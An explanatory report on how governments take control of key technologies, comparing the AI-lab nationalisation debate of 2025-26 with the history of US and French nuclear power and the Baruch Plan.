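# Government ownership and control of transformative technologies: nuclear power, aerospace and artificial intelligence

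## How states take control of a technology

Governments have many ways of taking control of a technology they consider vital. They can regulate the companies that build it, buy most of what those companies make, take shares in them, run them for the length of a war, or own the whole industry and keep everyone else out. The best known method is nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or industry into state ownership, with or without full payment. Many of the past examples come from nuclear power and aerospace. The current debate is about artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier AI companies, the few firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable models.

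That argument became pressing in 2025 and 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, the US government had for decades supported industry with grants and tax incentives and mostly avoided owning shares. Between January 2025 and the end of July 2026, it announced 37 deals involving direct ownership, worth $27.6 billion, according to *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026). Over the same period, AI models became harder to treat as ordinary products. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (mid-2026) points to Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws in software, and to the company's public quarrel with the Pentagon over military use. By June 2026, President Trump was talking about public stakes in AI companies. Alex Karp, head of the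 software company Palantir, said he had been telling other technology chiefs for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026).

### The forms of control

Roughly from weakest to strongest, the forms of control divide decisions, losses and profits between the state and a company's owners as follows.

| Form | Who decides | Who bears losses | Who receives profits |
|---|---|---|---|
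| Reporting duty | The company; the state only learns | Owners | Owners |
| Licence | The company, if a regulator agrees | Owners | Owners |
| Secrecy and export rules | The state, on who may know or buy | Owners, including lost sales | Owners, from the sales that remain |
| Procurement and priority orders | The state, as a customer that can jump the queue | Mostly owners; the state where it agrees to cover costs | Owners |
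| Golden share | The company, subject to a state veto on listed matters | Other shareholders | Other shareholders |
| Equity stake | The board; the state has whatever votes its shares carry | All shareholders, the state among them | All shareholders, in proportion |
| Temporary requisition | The state | Usually the state | Owners get a fixed payment; the state keeps any surplus |
| Full ownership | The state | Taxpayers | The treasury |
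| Ban on private activity | The state alone | Taxpayers, and firms that lose their business | The treasury, if there are any |

A reporting duty leaves every business decision to the company. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders first and direct supplies for national defence. Licensing also lets the government refuse permission. A company that wants to run a nuclear power station in the United States must first satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it can do so safely.

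A government can use secrecy and export rules to destroy a product's market without intervening in the company that makes it. It can also use them to raise income without owning a stake or taking any risk. Nvidia and AMD, which make chips, reportedly gained permission to export after agreeing to share revenue with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Governments can also use these rules to put pressure on other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the withdrawal of access to frontier AI as leverage over states that have no frontier AI company and depend on states that do.

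Procurement takes a large budget but no special law, whereas a government needs legal authority to make companies fill its orders first. In March 2020, President Trump used the Defense Production Act to make General Motors prioritize federal orders for ventilators, and the government still paid the company for them.

A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto certain company decisions, regardless of how much of the company it owns. The U.S. government made one a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in 2025. The share lets the government appoint one director and requires its consent for decisions such as moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad and buying competitors, according to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the share pays no dividends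 and carries no other voting rights.

A government takes an equity stake when it invests public money alongside other investors in return for part of a company's shares. The Commerce Department has invested $150 million in xLight, a private laser company, and has a much larger stake in the chipmaker Intel, of which it owns 10 percent. Some of the stakes counted in the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* are warrants and options, which are rights to buy shares later that the government may never use. Returns are also hard to track because federal budget rules count a share purchase as spending and have very little means of recognising what comes back, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

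The ranking is least exact for minority stakes and golden shares. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* observes that a government can hold a veto with no economic stake, and a tenth of the votes may well give it less control than a golden share that cost it nothing.

Requisition is the compulsory taking or use of private property, usually in an emergency and often for a limited time. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the American railways. The government paid their owners a rent equal to recent average earnings, covered the shortfall and returned the lines in 1920. Full ownership has no set end date. Britain's Post Office, for example, bought out the National Telephone Company in 1912 for about £12.5 million and ran the telephones for most of the century. A state that owns one producer can still allow others, so a ban on private activity, such as the American atomic monopoly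 of 1946, goes further than ownership.

### Motives, and the forms they favour

Adam Thierer argues against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that in every technological revolution people justify such control on grounds of safety, security, jobs and sharing the wealth. In the historical cases, states also took control to rescue failing firms. Four motives cover most cases, and each tends to lead to particular forms of control because what the state needs from the company depends on its motive.

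Armed forces need assured supply, secrecy and final control over how a technology is used, but they do not need dividends. Military need therefore leads first to contracts, priority orders and secrecy rules, and in war to requisition. The U.S. Steel share fits this pattern because it gives the government vetoes but no income. Trump (2025), in *Letter of November 20, 2025*, justifies the share by saying that national security depends on the company's continued operation.

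To keep a technology safe, a state needs the power to stop dangerous activity, which it can get through licensing or a ban. Ownership adds little to safety and may reduce it, since an agency that owns a reactor has to inspect itself.

A firm that needs rescuing needs cash from someone who can wait for a return. Employ America explains that loans suit companies that are close to steady revenue and can pay interest, while equity investors can wait longer. A rescuing government therefore tends to end up with shares, and with losses that private investors declined to bear. The US Treasury took about 60 percent of General Motors in 2009, sold its last shares in 2013 and lost more than $10 billion.

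A government that wants the public to share in the profits could take non-voting shares or tax the companies, without controlling how they are run. But proposals often include control as well. The Congressional Research Service reports that a 2026 Senate bill would move half the equity of certain AI companies into a public fund and give the fund voting rights and board seats.

A government's motive tends to match the form of control it chooses, but not always. Nvidia's and AMD's revenue-sharing began as an export control for security and became a way to raise money. Owning shares can also change what a government wants. Sandler notes in *State Capitalism in America* that the departments now buying into companies have promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments. That promise makes the government poorly suited to refuse those companies a licence.

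### Why "nationalisation" is too coarse a word for AI

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that runs on somebody's computers. The Cairo Review essay argues that the word "nationalisation" obscures the decisions that matter: who has custody of the weights, who may release the model, who gets access, and who has the final say when these people disagree. Owning the company does not automatically settle any of these questions.

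The essay's best evidence is from 2026, when the US government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. Anthropic held that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm, so a third party was involved in what formally looks like a matter between a company and a state. The government restricted access without acquiring any shares. Conversely, a government could own a tenth of an AI company and still get no advance notice of its next model.

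Soft nationalisation is the usual name for growing state control, through contracts, security rules, shares or pressure, over a company that stays in private hands. *Soft Nationalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term for a process in which the US government adds one form of control after another as its security worries grow, and takes full ownership only as a last resort. A reply to the post says that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

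The Cairo Review essay predicts that the United States will take control of AI in stages. First, the government uses reports and model evaluations to see what companies are developing. Next, it attaches conditions to training and release. Later, development becomes classified and the government gets priority over chips and power. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fall short or after a crisis. In mid-2026 the United States was somewhere in the first stage, with parts of the later stages already in place. An executive order that June rejected licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day channel for companies to show the government new models before release.

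China also directs private firms without taking them over, using plans, permits, party channels and state finance. The essay calls this state steering. Beijing can already make a private AI company behave like a national asset, so it has little reason to seize one. Seizure might also drive away the company's best researchers and cause it to fall behind. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI firms with both state and private venture capital, which found that 71 percent had received state money first. The Service adds that such investments often come with decision rights.

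The main weakness of soft nationalisation as a concept is its vagueness. If handing over safety-test results is a step towards nationalisation, then so is certifying an airliner, yet nobody thinks the state owns Boeing. The term is useful only when it comes with a specific claim about who can overrule whom. Legal title still matters, because it determines who receives the profits. In the United States, the Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation, normally fair market value, when it takes private property. But title might give a government less than it seems to. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, stresses tacit knowledge, the know-how that staff carry in their heads, which a government could lose if engineers resigned after it seized a lab's model weights and computers.

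### Private origins and the choice of analogy

The atomic bomb, which most arguments about state control of AI cite at some point, is a flawed comparison because it began inside government. When Congress legislated in 1946, the government had no private bomb industry to buy out and no foreign customers to cut off. Private firms developed modern AI, and they have users and investors all over the world. Large American technology companies spent roughly $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and a handful of companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500 share index, by the Congressional Research Service's figures. The atomic case cannot help predict the financial effects of taking over even part of this industry.

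Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One difference that researchers keep raising is that states controlled nuclear technology from early on, while private industry dominates AI. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, widens the range of policies people will discuss, and can teach us something even when a nuclear policy would fail for AI. These reasons justify using nuclear history as a source of warnings, but they help less in judging what nationalisation would do to a technology, which calls for similar cases. Some of the reviewed studies also concede that a single historical example is weak evidence.

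*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), shows how much depends on the choice of analogy. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, considering whether each was dangerous, had both civilian and military uses, was hard for newcomers to enter, and involved physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology meets all four criteria. Encryption was dangerous and had both kinds of use, but newcomers could enter easily and there were no physical assets to control.

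Vermeer's choice of policy depends largely on AI's risks and requirements. If AI is dangerous, expensive and tied to hardware that governments can monitor, Vermeer looks to nuclear governance and something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the risks are minimal, the internet is the model and governments should leave most of the work to private bodies. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering is the better guide, with norms that scientists and public institutions work out together. Encryption is a cautionary example because American export controls failed to stop the spread of algorithms and software, and they put security in conflict with economic strength.

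AI fits more than one of these descriptions. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of specialised hardware, as nuclear technology does, but the finished weights can be copied onto a disk, like encryption software. People who agree on every fact may therefore consider state control feasible if they are thinking about training, or hopeless if they are thinking about copying. The Cairo Review essay reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objects to the nuclear analogy because he recommends his chips to his family and atomic bombs to nobody. It also warns that talk of AI as a weapon could push Washington and Beijing into treating it as one.

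According to Vermeer, American policymakers held on to the idea of sole ownership of atomic technology for years after it had become implausible, and a monopoly over frontier AI might prove just as unrealistic. Even the nuclear analogy, then, does not settle the matter in favour of state ownership.

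## Nuclear power: state monopoly in the United States and France

The US government put its claim to sole ownership of atomic technology into law on August 1, 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, when President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. Five months later the army handed the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

### What Congress took in 1946

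Section 5 of the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the AEC title to all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. The term covered plutonium and enriched uranium, which has an increased share of the isotope that splits easily. Nobody else could own any, though hospitals and laboratories could borrow amounts too small for a bomb. Mining companies could still own and mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell or ship it, and the AEC could requisition it.

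Section 4 made the AEC the only lawful owner of plants that produced fissionable material, apart from research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Section 7 allowed the AEC to license a civilian use 90 days after reporting to Congress on its likely effects, but not if the activity produced fissionable material along the way. Because a reactor fuelled with ordinary uranium makes plutonium as it runs, this condition ruled out nearly every private power station that anyone might have wanted to build.

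Owners had a right to just compensation, and Section 13 let the AEC set the amount. An owner who thought the amount too low received half of it at once and could sue for more. Because there was no private bomb industry to buy out, patents were the main private property at stake.

Section 11 abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and required inventors to report such inventions within 60 days. Owners could keep civilian patents, but the AEC could declare a patent "affected with the public interest". The AEC and its licensees could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could stop them. A Patent Compensation Board, made up of AEC employees, considered claims for payment. The AEC had to consider how useful the invention was and how much federal money had gone into it, and claimants could appeal to a federal appeals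 court. The best-known claim came from Enrico Fermi and the Italian colleagues who had patented the use of slowed neutrons, on which the wartime reactors relied. The government paid them $300,000 in 1953, a good part of which went to legal costs.

Section 10 went furthest, creating a category called restricted data that covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the AEC decided to release it. Such information was secret automatically, whoever produced it, and lawyers later called it "born secret". Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Congress also forbade exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until enforceable international safeguards existed. This cut off even Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

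The main test of the 1946 act's secrecy clause came in 1979, after a later act had carried the clause forward. Howard Morland, a journalist with no access to classified documents, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Morland's article. The government dropped the case in September, after a Madison newspaper published a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same material. No appeal court ever decided whether Congress may classify ideas that private citizens reach on their own. The secrecy clause, the most far-reaching part of the 1946 act, is therefore also the least certain in law. It is the part that would matter most for a privately invented technology, because it applies to knowledge that the state neither owns nor paid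 for.

Five civilian commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, controlled all this. Scientists had fought an earlier bill, drafted in the War Department, because they feared that it would put army officers in charge. Under the final act, an officer still headed the AEC's military division, and a Military Liaison Committee could take objections through the service secretaries to the president, who made the final decision. Congress also set up an 18-member Joint Committee to oversee the AEC, which had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

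### Private contractors in government plants

The AEC owned nearly everything but had contractors operate most of it. In January 1947 it inherited from the Manhattan Project about 4,000 civilian government workers and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state, where it had replaced DuPont, which had worked for a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

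Section 4 barred contractors from subcontracting without permission and required them to report on their work, accept frequent inspections and follow the AEC's safety and security rules. The president decided each year how much fissionable material the plants would make. Under the usual contract, the government reimbursed the company's costs and paid a fixed fee, so the company risked almost no capital and could not profit from higher output.

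The contractors gained knowledge. General Electric and Westinghouse ran the government laboratories that designed reactors for submarines, and later sold most of America's power reactors. The monopoly thus let in a few large firms and excluded their competitors, although the opening section of the act that established it lists "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims.

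### Opening the field in stages

By 1954 the Cold War concerns that had justified the government's nuclear monopoly were pushing Congress to open the field to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) finds that the country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials worried about its prestige because Britain was making progress and the Soviet Union might get ahead. The AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that "power hungry countries" would drift towards Moscow if it won the race to build civilian reactors.

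The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the technical information they had been asking for. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) first issued a construction permit if a company's preliminary safety case looked acceptable, then an operating licence once the finished plant met the requirements. The government still owned the fuel. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for the companies in its own laboratories, to subsidise some of the companies' own research, and to waive charges for the use of fuel for seven years. The companies would pay to build and run the plants.

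The second stage dealt with accidents. In 1957 an AEC study estimated that the worst conceivable release from a reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover, and manufacturers told Congress they would not continue without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the $60 million of private cover, added up to $500 million from the government, and capped liability for any one accident at the total of $560 million. The cap was 8 percent of the property damage in the AEC's worst case, and people with losses beyond it would have had to ask Congress for help. Operators paid the government $30 a year per megawatt of heat output for its cover, or $21,000 for a 700-megawatt reactor.

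Congress meant the scheme to last ten years but has kept extending it, most recently to 2065. Since the 1970s it has replaced the federal money with contributions that all reactor owners must make after a serious accident, and the total available is now around $16 billion. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost private insurers about $71 million and did not draw on the federal guarantee. The government therefore spent little on a guarantee that was very valuable to the industry, though that was partly luck.

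In 1964 Congress allowed companies to own nuclear fuel and required them to stop leasing it from the government by mid-1973. The government kept the enrichment plants, so a utility could buy its own uranium but still had to pay the AEC to enrich it.

### Promoting and policing

The 1954 act left the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the agency tried to ensure safety without imposing rules heavy enough to hold back the industry. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology at birth.

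In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts had reservations, but the agency granted the construction permit. Walker and Wellock treat the decision as early evidence that the wish to promote private reactors could affect the agency's judgement on safety. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, although nobody was hurt.

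Such disputes eroded public trust, and in 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. Research, promotion and weapons went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

This conflict of interest came from giving one agency two duties. It did not depend on state ownership, since the Detroit reactor was private. State ownership made the conflict worse at the weapons plants, where the government inspected itself. The Department of Energy now estimates that cleaning up those sites will cost more than $500 billion.

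### Selling the enrichment business

Uranium enrichment was the last large part of the monopoly that the government gave up. In 1993 it moved its two working plants, in Kentucky and Ohio, into a government-owned corporation called USEC. In July 1998 it sold the whole company on the stock market at $14.25 a share. The Treasury received about $1.9 billion, including money that the company borrowed for the purpose. The government remained responsible for the old pollution.

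USEC's plants used a wartime method that consumed enormous amounts of electricity, while its European competitors had moved to much more efficient centrifuges. The company also acted as the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had advised President Clinton, objected that a private owner would have a commercial reason to buy less Russian uranium whenever its own was cheaper to produce. USEC completed the Russian purchases in 2013, but it closed its last plant that year, failed to obtain a $2 billion federal loan guarantee for new centrifuges, and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. Its shareholders kept 5 percent of the reorganised company, now called Centrus.

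Private ownership was only partly to blame for this, because the machines were already obsolete when the state sold the business. But the sale left the government without direct control of a supply it considered vital, and it has been paying to rebuild that supply ever since. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to three enrichment companies, including a subsidiary of Centrus.

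### France: one customer and one design

When France began developing nuclear power, the state already owned the electricity industry. In 1946 it had merged more than a thousand private companies into a state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), and paid their shareholders in bonds. A separate state agency handled atomic research. EDF was the only large customer a reactor builder could have, so it dominated the field without needing the secrecy or patent clauses of the American act.

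In March 1974, after the first oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that EDF would order 13 large reactors within two years. Parliament did not vote on the plan. EDF bought almost everything from one manufacturer, Framatome, which built to a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse. EDF repeated each design many times and borrowed cheaply with state backing. By 1999 it had connected 58 reactors to the grid. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from less than a tenth in 1973 to about three quarters in 1990.

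American utilities, by contrast, ordered many different designs and cancelled about a hundred reactors. The French programme had failings too. France's national audit court later put its construction cost at €96 billion in 2010 money, and the cost per unit of capacity roughly doubled between the first plant and one of the last. EDF overestimated demand and exported the surplus electricity in the late 1980s. France had no independent nuclear safety authority until 2006.

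State ownership explains only part of France's success. Britain's generating board was also state-owned, but a reactor it began building at Dungeness in 1965 did not supply power until 1983. Public ownership made a large standardised programme possible in France, but EDF still had to choose a design that worked and stick to it. France also had little domestic coal or oil, which gave governments of every party a reason to continue the programme.

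### EDF's flotation and buy-out

In November 2005 the French government sold a minority of EDF's shares to the public, at €32 each for individual buyers. In July 2022 it offered to buy them back at €12. An individual who bought at the flotation and sold at that price lost 62.5 percent, not counting dividends. The state already owned 84 percent of the company and spent about €9.7 billion on the rest, including bonds convertible into shares. Minority shareholders went to court and lost, and the state completed the purchase in June 2023.

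The offer was about 50% above the last share price before the announcement, but government decisions had helped to lower that price. A 2011 rule obliged EDF to sell part of its nuclear output to competitors at a fixed low price. In January 2022, with an election approaching and energy prices soaring, the government raised the amount EDF had to sell by a fifth to hold down household bills. EDF estimated the cost at about €8 billion. Expropriation risk is investors' term for the chance that a state will take an asset, or its profits, for less than they are worth. EDF's minority shareholders faced a mild form of this risk years before anyone proposed to nationalise their shares.

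Technical problems hurt EDF as much as politics did. In late 2021 engineers found cracks in the pipes of several reactors, and inspections and repairs cut nuclear output in 2022 to its lowest level in more than thirty years. EDF lost €17.9 billion that year. A new reactor at Flamanville in Normandy was ten years late and would end up costing about four times its budget of €3.3 billion. EDF would have needed new capital whoever owned it. In 2023 nuclear output recovered and EDF made a profit of €10 billion, all of which now belonged to the state. The minority shareholders had sold near the company's low point, although nobody could be sure of that in the summer of 2022.

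### Did the American monopoly delay nuclear power?

The argument that the US state monopoly held back commercial nuclear power rests mainly on secrecy. Under limits on information imposed in 1946, most American engineers could not legally learn what they needed to know to design a reactor for eight years. Utility executives were interested in nuclear electricity before 1954, but Walker and Wellock write that the limits had "thwarted" commercial uses. Industry representatives told Congress in 1953 that they could make no progress until it relaxed the limits.

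Events after 1954 weaken the claim, because most utilities held back even though the law no longer kept them out. Nuclear plants were certain to cost more than coal or oil plants, many engineering questions were open, and managers at a 1957 symposium expected no quick profits for a decade. No American utility ordered a reactor expecting it to be cheaper than coal until December 1963, when a New Jersey company chose one for Oyster Creek. Coal would have been just as cheap if Congress had opened the field in 1946, so utilities would have had the same reason to wait.

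State ownership alone cannot explain why the United States was not the first country to supply nuclear power to a grid, because the Soviet Union and Britain also had state monopolies. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to the grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger station in 1956. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, followed in December 1957. The American government had given priority to weapons and submarines, and Shippingport grew out of the naval programme.

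On this evidence, the monopoly delayed private entry by up to eight years and useful electricity by much less. It may have had a larger effect on the kind of reactor America built. The firms working within the monopoly knew the submarine reactor design best, and they sold it to everyone else before the alternatives had been tested much.

### Could private owners have borne the risk alone?

Two of the five companies and groups that had announced nuclear plants by August 1955 decided to proceed without government assistance. Private investors were therefore willing to pay for construction, at least on a small scale. In 1956 Congress narrowly rejected a bill by Albert Gore and Chet Holifield that would have had the AEC build six pilot plants itself, but the industry grew anyway. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse won orders by promising complete plants at a fixed price. Both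 companies survived their combined losses on those contracts, which were later estimated at close to $1 billion.

But these companies did not bear the risk alone. The state had paid for the basic research and owned the fuel. Utilities were regulated monopolies that could usually pass their costs on to customers. Above all, nobody was prepared to accept unlimited liability for an accident, and the Price-Anderson Act limited that liability in 1957. The claim is right about catastrophic accidents, which no private insurer then offered to cover in full, but it is too strong about building costs in the early years, when plants were small and electricity demand was rising fast.

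The argument became more convincing as reactors got larger. Two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the first that an American utility had both started and finished in decades, came into service in 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and federal loan guarantees covered about $12 billion of the borrowing. Fixed-price commitments at Vogtle and at a sister project in South Carolina drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy in 2017. The South Carolina utilities then abandoned their project after spending about $9 billion, which their customers are still paying for.

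### The Westinghouse agreement of 2025

After Vogtle, no American utility wanted to build the next reactor, and the government began to offer money on a scale not seen since the AEC. According to a filing by the Canadian uranium producer Cameco (2025), the Commerce Department signed a binding term sheet on October 28, 2025, with Westinghouse's two owners, Cameco (49 percent) and the Canadian investment group Brookfield (51 percent). The government agreed to arrange financing and help with permits for at least $80 billion worth of new Westinghouse reactors in the United States.

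In return, according to Cameco, the government may receive 20 percent of whatever Westinghouse pays out to its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion, so payouts totaling $27.5 billion would give it $2 billion. The right takes effect only when the government has made a final investment decision and signed definitive contracts for the $80 billion of reactors. If that happens by January 2029, and Westinghouse looks likely to be worth $30 billion or more on the stock market, the government can force the company to go public. Its right to a share of the payouts would then become a warrant for shares worth 20 percent of the company's market value above $17.5 billion. At a value of $30 billion, those shares would be worth $2.5 billion, or about 8 percent of the company.

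These terms are good for the existing owners, who bought Westinghouse in 2023 at a valuation of about $8 billion. The government therefore shares only in gains well beyond what they paid, and only after it brings in a very large volume of orders. The term sheet gives it no general power to run the company. The funding is also insecure. Cameco warns investors that the government may rely on "unconventional funding mechanisms", and that Congress or a court might find the commitments unlawful.

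In June 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally committed some of the money, as $17.5 billion in loans for parts that take years to make, such as pressure vessels, for up to ten AP1000s. Each loan supports a pair of reactors, and Westinghouse and a utility or energy company must first commit $500 million each, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). The government would therefore lend an average of $3.5 billion for every $1 billion of equity before construction begins.

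Private investors may soon be able to buy shares in Westinghouse, which filed confidentially for a flotation in July 2026 without waiting for the government to demand one. World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026) gives the company's own projections of construction costs before interest, which are $20 billion to $26 billion for an early project and $14 billion to $17 billion once the industry has built ten reactors and orders keep coming. France's unit costs rose under far more favourable conditions, which is a reason to doubt the lower figures.

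The largest commitment so far is a $120 billion framework with South Korea, outlined by the Commerce Department, for six AP1000s and two Korean-designed reactors in the United States. The total includes $20 billion for overruns. The first two reactors would stand on federal land, and Korean companies would take a "significant minority" stake in Westinghouse, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). The two governments agreed on an advance payment of $10 billion by the end of 2026, mainly for parts with long delivery times. When they announced the framework, they had not yet settled sites, schedules or commercial terms. The US government has no claim on Westinghouse's profits without definitive contracts for the reactors.

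## How other countries reacted to the American atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 governed American plants, patents and secrets. Abroad, it first affected Britain and Canada, allies that had helped build the bomb and expected to keep sharing the work.

### The break with Britain and Canada

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb before it had an American partner. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Britain put its own project aside in 1943 to join the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. In return, Roosevelt agreed with Churchill in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 to pool research and not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent, and at Hyde Park in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war.

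Congress knew about neither promise. Roosevelt had never shown the Quebec Agreement to the Senate, and American officials lost their copy of the Hyde Park agreement among his papers, so they were puzzled when the British mentioned it. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." But senators who had read the Quebec Agreement might well have voted the same way, because a British spy was in the news while the bill was under debate. In February 1946, the public learned that a Soviet cipher clerk had defected in Canada, and 22 arrests followed. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told senators that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information to Soviet agents. Members then changed a clause on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control".

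In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested it in October 1952. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from American atomic research, was only part of the reason. Prime Minister Clement Attlee's government had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before Truman signed the act, and Canada, which the act cut off just as completely, never built a bomb. American secrecy did rule out the cheaper option of relying on a joint programme, and it forced British scientists to rediscover things their own colleagues had helped to discover at Los Alamos.

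The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in stages. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted on the bomb's use and let the United States have two years' output of uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, in exchange for limited information. Ten years later, after Britain had exploded a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, Congress let the president share weapons secrets with close allies, and Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement. The new law reserved the most sensitive information for allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own weapons, so it rewarded Britain for the programme that the 1946 act had encouraged. France did not qualify, and tested its own bomb in 1960.

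### A plan for world ownership

While Congress was writing a national atomic monopoly into law, the State Department was designing an international one. In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, one of the five, came up with the central idea of their plan.

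The Acheson-Lilienthal report started from the finding that a ban relying only on "inspection and similar police-like methods" offered "no prospect for security" (quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*). A plant making fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the country that owned it intended to do with it in the future.

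The report proposed replacing national owners with an Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and own the plants that turned ore into bomb material. Countries and companies could still do research and other work on too small a scale to yield a weapon. Any large plant outside the Authority's hands would be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to guess at intentions. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants across many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no great lead over its neighbours. The Authority would also need first-rate scientists because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its account of the report, a body that only enforced the rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

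Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. He presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs and its secrets in stages, as the controls came into force.

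### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same steps in the opposite order, with a treaty banning nuclear weapons first and measures to check compliance afterwards. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

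The veto mattered to the Soviet Union because most UN members were politically closer to the United States. Without a veto, a body with an American-leaning majority could have owned Soviet uranium and ordered punishments. The timing of the 1946 act did not help the American case either. Truman signed it on August 1, during the talks, so his delegates were offering to share knowledge that Congress had just made it a crime to disclose.

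Stalin's cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show that both men were careful about how the Soviet position looked. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Molotov in October 1946 that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved an addition to the Soviet proposal calling for permanent international control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference, according to the Department of Energy. On December 30 the commission adopted Baruch's recommendations by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union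 and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the result meaningless.

Acheson and Lilienthal disliked Baruch's changes, but Washington never considered concessions on the plan's main structure, so a gentler plan was never tested. Evidence from Moscow suggests that it would have failed too. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

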